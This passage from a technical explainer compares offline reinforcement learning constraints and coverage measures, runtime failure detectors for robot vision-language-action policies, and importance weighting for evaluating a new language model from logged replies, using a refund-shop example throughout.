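Researchers usually compare these methods on D4RL, a collection of logged data from simulated robots. Its locomotion datasets cover three robots controlled by policies ranging from random to expert. The AntMaze datasets are harder because a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching the goal of a maze, and the learner has to join pieces of different logged routes. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The results below are from Mao and colleagues, averaged over 15 locomotion and six AntMaze datasets. ANQ is their neighbourhood method.

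| Method | Constraint | Locomotion | AntMaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCQ | Support | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| BEAR | Support | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| CQL | Density | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| IQL | Logged actions only | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| SPOT | Support | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 79.6 | 73.6 |

The wide range among the three support methods suggests that how a constraint is implemented matters at least as much as its type. ANQ also searches further from bad logged actions than from good ones. Its lead grew when the researchers mixed more random data into the expert data, and when they deleted part of the AntMaze data. But when they made the neighbourhoods too large, the value estimates diverged in some runs, as they do without any constraint.

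*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a remaining bias in SPOT. SPOT's penalty depends on how common an action is, so it still favours common actions over rare ones inside the support. In a small grid task where the logging policy chose the right move less and less often near the goal, SPOT failed once the wrong move became common. Gao and colleagues instead apply a fixed penalty for leaving the support and none within it. This raised the score from 86.0 to 100.9 on one hopper dataset and from 58.4 to 65.6 on one halfcheetah dataset. However, a small error in an estimated probability near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off.

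Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, connect several constraints with a single setting, λ. With α controlling how strongly the policy responds to differences in value, their best policy is proportional to

exp(Q(x, a) / α) × β(a | x)^(λ/α).

Suppose approving a mid-sized refund is better than refusing it by 2α. With λ at zero, the staff's habits have no effect within the support, and the policy approves 88% of the time. With λ equal to α, which gives a KL constraint, it approves 39% of the time. With λ at 2α, it approves 5% of the time, and at higher settings it mostly imitates the staff's most common choice. The method, ACPO, adjusts λ during training. λ typically rose at first, when the value estimates were poor, and fell later.

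In the zero setting, the result depends heavily on the model of the logging policy. If that model gives large approvals a probability of 0.1% instead of zero, the policy will approve 88% of them too, provided they look equally valuable. Han and colleagues found a milder case in tests on two datasets, where one of their probability models gave too much probability to logged actions they had deliberately altered, and the policy's scores fell.

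On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ACPO scored a total of 802.7, barely ahead of the best rival's 798.3, and two rivals beat it on AntMaze. The results on NeoRL2 are more informative. This benchmark has seven tasks based on areas such as industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delays, outside disturbances and limited data. The logged data scored a total of 426.2, and ACPO scored 512.2. Five of the six earlier reinforcement learning methods scored less than the data, so a user would have done better to keep the old policy than to switch to one of those five. On a simulated blood-glucose task, the data scored 73.9, ACPO scored 94.9, and four of the earlier methods scored between 8.1 and 11.0. ACPO scored below the data on one task, 67.1 against 73.6, and each figure averages only three training runs.

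All of these scores measure reward. A policy can score highly after leaving the support, so the scores don't establish that any constraint kept the policy inside it.

### Concentrability

Theorists need a measure of how well data cover a policy that acts repeatedly, since its actions also affect which situations it meets. They use concentrability, a bound on the ratio of target to data probabilities:

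d(x, a) / μ(x, a) ≤ C for every situation x and action a.

Here d(x, a) is how often the target policy would meet the situation and take the action, with later steps discounted, and μ(x, a) is how often the pair occurs under the process that produced the data. With a single logging policy, the ratio is the product of two others:

[d(x) / μ(x)] × [π(a | x) / β(a | x)].

The second factor is the importance weight, which is 6.25 for approving a mid-sized request. If the shop's generosity attracted more claims and doubled the share of mid-sized requests, the first factor would be 2 and the product would be 12.5.

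Concentrability can fail even when positivity holds. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the example of a queue that gets busier under the new policy. Suppose the server in a standard queue model is busy 50% of the time under the old policy and 60% under the new one. Every queue length is possible under both, but the new policy makes a queue of 10 about five times as likely and a queue of 50 about 7,300 times as likely. No finite C bounds the ratio at every length. Yet long queues are so rare that the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions is only 0.14. Mehrabi and Wager prove that capping the ratios gives accurate estimates in such cases, under stated conditions on the process and the quality of the inputs.

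Kumar and colleagues use a related coefficient, also written C here, to explain why a constraint can be too loose or too tight. It measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data, and equals 1 if the logging policy is the only one permitted. In their bound, the final error is at most

γCδ / (1 − γ)² + A / (1 − γ),

where δ is the average error in the updates, taking the worst permitted policy, and A measures how much value is lost at each step by excluding better policies. Suppose γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.01. A tight constraint with C = 1 and A = 0.5 gives a bound of 5.9, and a loose one with C = 10 and A = 0 gives 9. One in between, with C = 3 and A = 0.1, gives 3.7.

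These are conditions on probabilities, so a finite log can still have gaps. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, show that training can exploit such gaps when it scores policies with importance weights. In the refund log, with the invented return rates from the worst-case bounds, refusing all large requests gives an average return rate of 0.595. If the policy approves them all, the 50 logged refusals get zero weight. Dividing by the total weight, which many analysts do to make the estimate steadier, then raises the average to 0.611. The estimate rises only because the customers least likely to return have dropped out of it, and the log has no evidence that these approvals help.

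Testing on held-out data may not reveal the problem, because the same cases can drop out there too. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill found that thresholds on estimated propensities were not enough either, since a model can overestimate the probability of untried actions. They allow an action only if the log contains it in a nearby situation. Attackers could also create gaps in the data deliberately. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 1% of a dataset can reduce its coverage and cut performance by 90%.

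### Why covering one good policy can be enough

An ordinary learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, so a single badly overestimated policy can mislead it. To rule this out, the data would have to cover every policy it might choose. A pessimistic learner picks the policy with the highest lower bound instead. Let V(π) be a policy's true value, L(π) a lower bound on it, π̂ the policy that the learner picks and π* a good policy that the data cover. Then

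V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) = V(π*) − g,

where g is the gap between the good policy's true value and its lower bound. The first step holds because L is a lower bound, and the second because the learner picked the policy with the highest one. The result depends only on g, which is small if the data cover the good policy well. Poor coverage of other policies just lowers their bounds, which makes the learner less likely to pick them.

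In the earlier example, a pessimistic learner would value paying double at the lowest figure the shop considers possible. Phoning would keep its value of £25, and the policy would approve claims. This would require good data on approvals but none on paying double.

One way to get a lower bound is to subtract a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With a penalty of £50 / √n, an action that appears 350 times in the log loses £2.67, one that appears 20 times loses £11.18, and one that appears once loses £50. The guarantee fails if the penalties are too small to make L a true lower bound. It is also only as good as the comparison policy, so if the data cover only mediocre policies, the learner might do no better than the best of them.

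### How the two fields' tools correspond

Some of these constraints and measures resemble the tools from causal inference.

| Causal inference | Offline reinforcement learning | What they share | Where the pairing fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positivity | Concentrability | Both require the data to include what the target policy does | Positivity only requires a probability above zero for each action in a situation. Concentrability limits the ratio and counts how often situations arise |
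| Trimming | Support threshold | Both use a cut-off on propensities | Trimming removes situations. A support threshold removes actions and has nothing to say when the situation itself is new |
| Worst-case bounds | Pessimism | Both allow for bad outcomes outside the data | Worst-case bounds report both ends of a range and follow from the limits of the outcome. Pessimism keeps only the lower end and often depends on a penalty that somebody has to tune |

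The first pairing comes from Mehrabi and Wager, who describe a common form of concentrability as essentially equivalent to bounds on both the ratio for situations and the ratio for actions. The other two pairings are inferences from how the methods work, so a proof about trimming doesn't carry over to a support threshold.

Removing situations affects customers differently from removing actions. A policy built on trimming at 0.1 would pass mid-sized requests to staff. A support threshold of 10% keeps those requests but removes approval as an option, so the policy refuses all 250, including the 8% that staff would have approved. It refuses them only because the data contain too few approvals.

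The log contains no request similar to a refund on a cancelled flight, but the model of the logging policy will still produce probabilities for one. If it gives 50% to each of the two actions, both pass the threshold and the constraint has no effect.

### New situations

Constraining actions may therefore leave the larger problem unsolved. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested whether policies fail mainly because their value estimates are wrong or for other reasons, including poor choices in unfamiliar situations. They trained policies offline on six D4RL tasks, then continued training them online. Throughout, they compared each policy's actions with those of a trained expert in situations from the training data, held-out data and the policy's own attempts.

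In many of the tasks, practice brought the policy closer to the expert only in the situations it met during its own attempts. Its error in those situations was also the best predictor of performance. Its errors on the training and held-out data often stayed flat, so tests on held-out data would have missed the problem in the policy's own attempts. This suggests that these methods were already learning about as much as they could from familiar situations.

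Better data helped. Park and colleagues added random noise to an expert's actions while collecting data, which made the actions worse but took the robot to more situations. Policies trained on the noisier data generally did better. The researchers also tried adjusting the policy's actions while it ran:

a ← a + η × (slope of Q at a),

where η sets the size of the step. This improved performance in many of their eight test tasks. It is an uncomfortable result for anyone worried about extrapolation, because the adjustment pushes actions towards higher estimated values in situations where those estimates have the least support. The values were evidently good enough on these simulated robots, but that may not hold elsewhere.

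Park and colleagues compared ways to turn values into a policy. One method imitates logged actions and gives better ones exponentially larger weights. Another adjusts the policy towards higher-valued actions, with a penalty for moving away from the logged ones. The second method did about as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. Park and colleagues partly attribute this to the first method's weights. A case with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with e², so a few cases can dominate training. But the second method also goes somewhat beyond the logged actions, so the method that performed better was the one that stayed less strictly within the data.

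Among the newer constraints, Mao and colleagues define their neighbourhoods around actions logged in known situations, and Han and colleagues average their constraint over the situations in the data, so neither directly addresses unfamiliar situations.

### When the data matter more than the reward

Staying inside the data can shape a policy so strongly that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many with rewards that were all zero, random, or the reverse of the true ones. On several hopper datasets, agents trained with these wrong rewards learned to move forward without falling. They often did better than a policy that only imitated the data, and sometimes better than agents trained with the true reward.

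This happens because the recording stops when the hopper falls. Long recordings therefore show good behaviour, and anything after a fall is outside the data. A pessimistic learner gives those states low values, so its policy tends to keep the hopper upright, where the recordings continue. Li, Misra and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the supplied reward under an added constraint, that the policy stays inside the support over the long run. If every policy that meets this constraint is good, training with almost any reward will produce a good policy.

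The effect disappeared when the data didn't have this property. Every halfcheetah recording is 1,000 steps long, so length carries no information, and in most cases agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than imitation. They also did worse than agents trained with true rewards on hopper and walker datasets that mixed many earlier policies, because the agents could stay inside the support in many ways, some of them bad.

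This complicates Park and colleagues' advice to collect data from more situations. Broad data help when the reward is right, because the policy has more good options and meets fewer unfamiliar situations, but narrow data from careful operators can keep the policy from doing damage when the reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues also removed every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and trained ordinary pessimistic learners on the rest. These learners performed comparably to the best specialised safety methods on all but one group of tasks, though the researchers call the results preliminary.

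One proposed way to estimate how much of a policy's good behaviour comes from the data is to retrain it with the wrong rewards. The measure is the best achievable return divided by the gap between that return and the worst return under the wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst agent trained with wrong rewards still gets 80, the measure is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. A higher value means that more of the good behaviour comes from the data.

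The data can also lead a policy to the wrong behavior. A pessimistic learner trained on the refund log would probably refuse every large request, even if the shop rewarded it for approving honest ones, because refusal is the only action in the log.

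## Flagging unfamiliar situations while a policy runs

Training constraints don't catch new kinds of request, such as the refund on a cancelled flight. The shop can't list every unfamiliar request in advance, but it can score each request as it arrives and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. To build the detector, a developer chooses how to represent a situation, picks a score, sets the threshold using normal runs held back from training, and decides what happens after an alarm.

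Robots are a convenient test case because each run ends in a visible success or failure. Several recent experiments use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

### Scoring a situation

A change in lighting alters thousands of pixels without changing a robot's task. Detectors therefore usually work on features, the numbers that the policy's neural network computes from its input. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) argues that anomalies in these features predict failure better than anomalies in the raw images.

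A density score estimates how probable a new situation's features are under the training distribution. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) describes logpZO, a method that learns to turn random noise into training features. For a new situation, it runs this process backwards and measures the size of the noise that would have produced the features. A large value means the features are improbable.

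Mahalanobis distance is simpler to compute. It measures how far the features f are from their training average μ, allowing for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. Suppose the shop records the amount of each claim and the value of the customer's whole order, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. A request that is two standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 4.2. If the claim is two standard deviations above average but the order is two below, the squared distance is 80. Neither amount is remarkable alone, but a large claim on a small order is.

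Other scores measure disagreement between models. An ensemble consists of several models trained on the same data from different starting points, and the score is how much their predictions differ. Römer and colleagues use random network distillation, which needs only two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs in familiar situations. In unfamiliar situations, which the second network wasn't trained on, their outputs tend to diverge.

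Another check is to have the policy generate several plans for the same situation and measure their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. Variance would be misleading, because plans that pass an obstacle on the left differ widely from plans that pass it on the right, even though both may be fine.

A detector can also compare successive plans. A robot might plan 20 movements, carry out ten and then plan another 20, so the last ten movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first ten of the new one. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses large differences between the overlapping parts as a sign of erratic behaviour. A stalled robot may still produce consistent plans, so Agia's system also uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about a video of the robot's progress.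 Together, the two detectors caught over 97% of failures in simulated and real tests.

### A threshold for the whole run

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one step can be far too high for a run. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

If steps were independent, the false alarm rate per step would have to be about one in 3,900 to limit false alarms to 5% of runs. But consecutive camera images are similar, so real steps aren't independent, and their dependence is hard to model. Developers can avoid modeling it by looking only at the highest score in each run.

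Conformal calibration sets a threshold using the highest score from each normal run. The developer collects n normal runs, sorts these scores in ascending order, and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 runs and α at 5%, this is the 95th score. The method assumes that a new normal run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

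This works whatever the score's distribution, but it needs at least 19 runs for a 5% limit. With 20, the threshold is simply the highest score. The limit also holds only on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. With 20 runs, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that more than a tenth of future normal runs will set off the alarm. Some versions, including the one in *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), let the threshold change during a run, and the limit still applies to the run as a whole.

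Exchangeability is a demanding assumption for a detector meant to notice change. If the calibration runs were in a tidy laboratory and the robot now works in a cluttered kitchen, more than 5% of its normal runs may score high enough to trigger false alarms. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar situations, because a detector that never raises an alarm also keeps false alarms below 5%.

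After an alarm, the robot can stop, backtrack or ask a person for help, which is a form of abstention. Agia argues that the urgency depends on the type of failure. An erratic robot may hit something and needs to stop at once, while a robot that has stalled can wait for a person.

### VLA-FAIL

Seligmann and colleagues' VLA-FAIL, published in June 2026, combines two detectors and needs no examples of failure. The first, last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), uses the features just before the network's final layer. The policies they studied produce plans from random noise, so the same image normally gives different features each time. LLMD removes this variation by always using the same noise sample. It calculates a separate distance for each position in the plan and takes the largest. A single average for all positions gave worse results on every task.

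The second detector, action chunk consistency (ACC), compares where the old and new plans would put the robot's gripper. It divides the average gap by the distance the new plan covers, so a gap of 1 cm counts as 0.1 in a 10 cm movement and 0.5 in a 2 cm movement. Each new result makes up 10% of a running average. A single change of plan therefore has little effect, but a lasting inconsistency takes seven rounds of planning to move the average halfway to its new level. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either detector's score exceeds its threshold.

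The researchers tested it on two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, after fine-tuning each on 100 demonstrations per task. There were six real tasks:

- Blocks: stack one small block on another.
- Drawer: open a drawer, put the red cubes in it and close it.
- Cups: put one cup inside another.
- Kitchen: move a toy carrot from a pan to a pot, replace the lid and put the pan in the sink.
- Stack T: stand two T-shaped objects on top of each other.
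- Mixer: put the cup named in the instruction into a toy mixer.

Each task had roughly 50 familiar layouts and 30 unfamiliar ones, which had changes such as new positions, new colours or extra objects. The robot could always complete the task. The table shows results with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on 20 successful runs. It omits Cups because the paper prints identical detection rates for the two models.

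| Task and model | Failures caught by ACC | Failures caught by LLMD | Failures caught by VLA-FAIL | False alarms in successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks, X-VLA | 47% | 7% | 52% | 0% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 40% | 96% | 96% | 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 50% | 61% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 89% | 1% | 89% | 12% |
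| Stack T, X-VLA | 89% | 87% | 89% | 0% |
| Stack T, π0.5 | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 90% | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

The ACC detector works well when the robot's movements become jerky, and the LLMD detector works well when the robot repeats an action endlessly or defaults to a movement that doesn't fit the scene. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

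Some of the false-alarm rates are based on very few runs. X-VLA succeeded at Stack T about 22 times, but 20 of those runs were used to set the threshold, so its 0% rate comes from about two runs. The highest rate, 33% for π0.5 on Drawer, is also the best measured, with about 67 successful runs. ACC caused false alarms in 25% of them and LLMD in 12%. Even if both detectors had met their 5% limits, raising an alarm when either one goes off could have produced false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues instead raise an alarm only when the situation is unfamiliar and the policy's plans are scattered. This keeps false alarms within the limit for a single detector, but it misses failures that show only one of these signs.

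False alarms are more of a problem when failures are rare. On one group of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 88% of runs. VLA-FAIL caught 78% of the failures and raised false alarms in only about 11% of the successful runs, yet 52% of its alarms were false.

Seligmann and colleagues compared VLA-FAIL with three methods that each sample 32 plans or noise values at every step: Römer and colleagues' entropy score, Agia's comparison of overlapping plans, and a measure of how well the policy's own training objective fits the plan it has just made. All three were too slow to run live, so the researchers applied them to recordings. Judged across all thresholds, VLA-FAIL was among the best three of the six scores on nearly every task, counting ACC and LLMD separately. But at the 5% setting, the entropy score caught 77% of π0.5's failures on Mixer, while VLA-FAIL caught 33%.

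To measure delay, the researchers counted a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run and averaged over a range of thresholds. Their published figures also depend on how often the policy succeeds. Dividing by the success rate removes this effect and puts VLA-FAIL's average alarm between 31% and 71% of the way through a run, depending on the task and model. But the measure doesn't account for when each failure began, so it can't show how much warning a person would get before an accident.

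VLA-FAIL slows planning only slightly. On a high-end graphics card, it increased the time to produce a plan from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5. It also needs one pass through the fine-tuning data, which took about an hour on Stack T and is impossible if the developer no longer has the data.

The choice of features affected accuracy more than the choice of score. Replacing Mahalanobis distance with logpZO or random network distillation, while keeping the same features, hardly changed average accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the three methods scored between 0.90 and 0.92 for X-VLA and between 0.72 and 0.76 for π0.5. Random network distillation on π0.5 dropped from 0.73 to 0.49 when the features came from varying noise instead of a fixed sample.

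### Learning from failures

Gu and colleagues' detector, SAFE, learns from both successful and failed runs. A small network reads the VLA's features at each step and produces a failure score. The researchers trained it on some tasks and tested it on others, because a general-purpose robot will often get instructions that nobody has collected failures for.

A failure detector can be judged by how often it gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where chance is 50%. Averaged over four simulated settings, one version of SAFE did this 81% of the time on the tasks it had trained on and 78% on new tasks. Mahalanobis distance fell from 80% to 67%, and in one setting from 88% to 53%. This version of the distance score also used failed runs, by subtracting the distance to past failures from the distance to past successes, so SAFE's advantage came from learning which features matter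 and not just from having extra data. In two of the four settings, a method that samples several plans did slightly better than SAFE on new tasks.

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure, so if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the good grasp counts as a failure too. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a detector to score the most suspicious step in a failed run higher than the most suspicious step in a successful one. This raised accuracy, with failures and successes weighted equally, by up to 11.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier detector that learned from failures.

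### When deployment differs from calibration

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on deployment runs that didn't resemble its calibration runs. The deployment runs included clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They then repeated some of the original tasks with similar changes, such as distracting objects or paraphrased instructions, and added these runs to SAFE's training data, calibration data or both.

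The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Each score is an average over thresholds set for false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| Setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, π0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
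| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every setting, but on the real robot with π0, both did worse than a detector that always predicts failure. Always predicting failure is useless in practice and scores well only because most of those runs failed, but the comparison still shows how weak SAFECAST and SAFE were after the conditions changed.

For π0 on the real robot, adding the changed runs only to the calibration data, which moves the threshold, raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, while adding them only to the training data raised it to 0.58. On a second measure, which compares failures caught with false alarms across thresholds, adding them to the calibration data helped more. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee and may do worse under changes unlike those they collected. For example, calibrating on clutter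 and paraphrases gives no assurance that the method will work with a broken camera.

### Distance and uncertainty as measures of novelty

LLMD detects unusual features, and ensembles detect disagreement among their members. Li, Lu and colleagues criticize using feature distance or uncertainty to detect novelty, and their criticism applies to both methods. They argue that better versions of the same scores can't solve the problem.

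In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The classifier had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so it produced largely the same features for both. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time.

To find the limit for any score of this kind, researchers trained a separate classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. This gave the classifier an unfair advantage, since a real detector doesn't see the unfamiliar images beforehand. Even so, its error on a difficult set of unfamiliar images was more than 5%, using features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data. Mahalanobis distance did worse than this limit, partly because it counts many irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features improved it by more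 than 10 percentage points on average. But the most useful features for one set of unfamiliar images were a poor choice for others, so a developer couldn't select them without knowing which unfamiliar images the detector would face.

Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input for a different reason: it measures a classifier's doubt about which known label is right. It can be high for a familiar input, like the smudged receipt, and low for an animal of an unknown species that looks exactly like a known one. Across 14 image models, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Disagreement among models doesn't solve this, because it shrinks as the training data grow. In Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment, more training data made a disagreement-based detector worse.

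A perfect density model can also rank values incorrectly. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for familiar data is the same at −3 and 3, although unfamiliar values are nearly always positive. If lower density counts as more suspicious, an unfamiliar value ranks as more suspicious than a familiar one 86% of the time. With a badly wrong model centred far to the left, larger values always rank as more suspicious, and the figure rises to 92%. The best score compares the familiar and unfamiliar densities, as likelihood-ratio methods for text are designed to do, but this requires some idea of what the unfamiliar data look like.

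Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unfamiliar inputs. It flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Novelty or failure

Gu et al. and Römer et al. argue that a robot's operator needs to know whether the robot will fail, not whether the situation is outside the training data, because an alarm for every new object or task that the policy can handle would make the robot much less useful.

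The reply also makes the experiment with dogs less worrying, although none of these studies tested this directly. A VLA's last layer computes movements from the features alone, so situations with identical features produce identical movements. If an unfamiliar mug produces the same features as a familiar one and the robot lifts it safely, no alarm was necessary, but if the mug is full and the robot tips it over, the feature distance will have given no warning.

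| What happens | A detector of novelty | A detector of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot handles an unfamiliar object well | May raise an unnecessary alarm | Stays silent if its training carries over to the object |
| The robot drops a familiar object | Misses it unless the scene then looks unusual | Can catch it if it resembles past failures |
| The robot calmly follows the wrong instruction | Usually misses it | Can catch it only if the training runs counted this as a failure |
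| A new kind of case causes harm months later | Can flag it on the first day | Has no outcomes to learn from yet |

VLA-FAIL predicts failure from unusual features and inconsistent plans, without training on any failures. This avoids the cost and danger of collecting failure examples, but it also means that unfamiliar but harmless situations can trigger false alarms.

For the shop, detecting novelty may work better than predicting failure, because a fraudulent refund may take months to discover, whereas a robot's failure is obvious by the end of the run. A failure detector trained on past frauds would have no examples involving flights and could easily give the first flight claim a low score. A novelty detector could flag that claim immediately, as long as the shop's records include the type of product. If they include only the amount, the detector can't distinguish a £90 flight from a £90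 pair of shoes.

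## Checking whether logged responses cover a new language model

Suppose the shop answers refund emails with a chatbot and wants to switch to a newer language model. It has a log of the old model's replies and of how satisfied the customers were. The old model is the logging policy, the new one is the target policy, and each whole reply counts as one action. The shop can use the log to estimate how satisfied customers would be with the new model if the log contains enough replies of the kind the new model would write.

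Positivity is usually easy to satisfy. A language model builds a reply from tokens (words or parts of words), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary some probability. The old model could therefore have written any reply that the new one might write, unless developers excluded unlikely tokens, as some do. Overlap is much harder to get, because most of those replies were so improbable under the old model that no log of a realistic size would contain them.

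### How small differences multiply

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the email and the tokens before it. The importance weight is therefore a product too:

w = Π π(tokenₜ | email, earlier tokens) / β(tokenₜ | email, earlier tokens), multiplied over all tokens t.

If the ratio has a geometric mean of 1.05 per token, a 100-token reply has a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. If the mean is 0.95, the weight is about 0.006. The first reply counts about 22,000 times as much as the second, even though both means are within 5% of 1. At 500 tokens, a mean of 1.05 gives a weight of about 39 billion.

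The effective sample size shrinks too, as it did for sequences of refund decisions. If reweighting one token would leave 95% of the sample, and the ratios are independent across tokens, reweighting 100 tokens would leave 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The effective sample size of 10,000 logged replies would then be about 59.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether weighting can still work for whole responses. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with a standard instruction. There were four target policies:

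- Clone: the same model and instruction with a different random seed.
- Parallel universes: the same model, told to imagine many possible responses and choose the one that would most improve the user's life.
- Premium: the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
- Unhelpful: Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead the user.

A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, also scored every response and served as the "oracle", meaning that the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They could therefore compare each estimate with the policy's average GPT-5 score, though that average reflects GPT-5's judgment rather than people's.

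The researchers computed the weights by feeding each logged response to the target model and reading off the probability it gave to each token. Some weights were as small as 10⁻¹³⁰. To stabilise the weights, they fitted one curve that rises with the judge's score and another that falls, then mixed both curves with a set of equal weights in the proportions that gave the steadiest estimate.

They also measured target-typicality coverage, the share of logged responses that look typical under the new model. A response counts as typical if its average surprisal per token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) is below a threshold that 90% of the new model's own responses fall below.

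| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Target-typicality coverage | Reported inflation of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9× |
| Parallel universes | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5× |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8× |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6× |

After stabilisation, every policy would pass the usual checks on effective sample size. But the weighted estimates ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, while guessing would get 50%.

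### Does low coverage explain the failure?

Landesberg and Narayan blame the failure mainly on coverage. They prove that the standard error of a weighted estimate is at least

(σ / √n) × (0.9 / √c) × √(1 + χ²),

where c is the target-typicality coverage, σ is the smallest amount of noise in the score of any typical response, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies within the typical region. If the inflation in the table is the product of the last two terms, it splits up as follows.

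| Target policy | Reported inflation | Coverage term, 0.9 / √c | Left for the divergence term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Parallel universes | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 |
| Premium | 23.8 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Unhelpful | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 |

Coverage explains very little of the error inflation. It is 19%, but it would have to be about 0.14% to inflate the error 24-fold by itself. The policy with the largest inflation also has the best coverage of the three changed policies. Most of the inflation must therefore come from differences in how the two models distribute probability among responses typical of both.

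Even that is uncertain, because the appendix proves the bound but gives no formula for the inflation figures. Under the bound, an inflation of 60.5 would limit the effective sample size to 0.03% (1 / 60.5²), but the table lists 0.6%. The two figures may still be compatible, because an effective sample size estimated from a sample can be too high, as it was for the refund log, but nobody can check this without the formula.

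The bound also doesn't apply to the estimates that failed, because its proof uses the true importance weights and the 47% came from stabilised ones. A simpler explanation, which the study did not test, is that stabilising made the weights nearly equal. When weights average 1, the weighted average can differ from the plain average by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the scores. An effective sample size of 95.4% means the weights have a standard deviation of 0.22. The estimate for the parallel-universes policy could therefore differ from the logging policy's average score by at most about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation.

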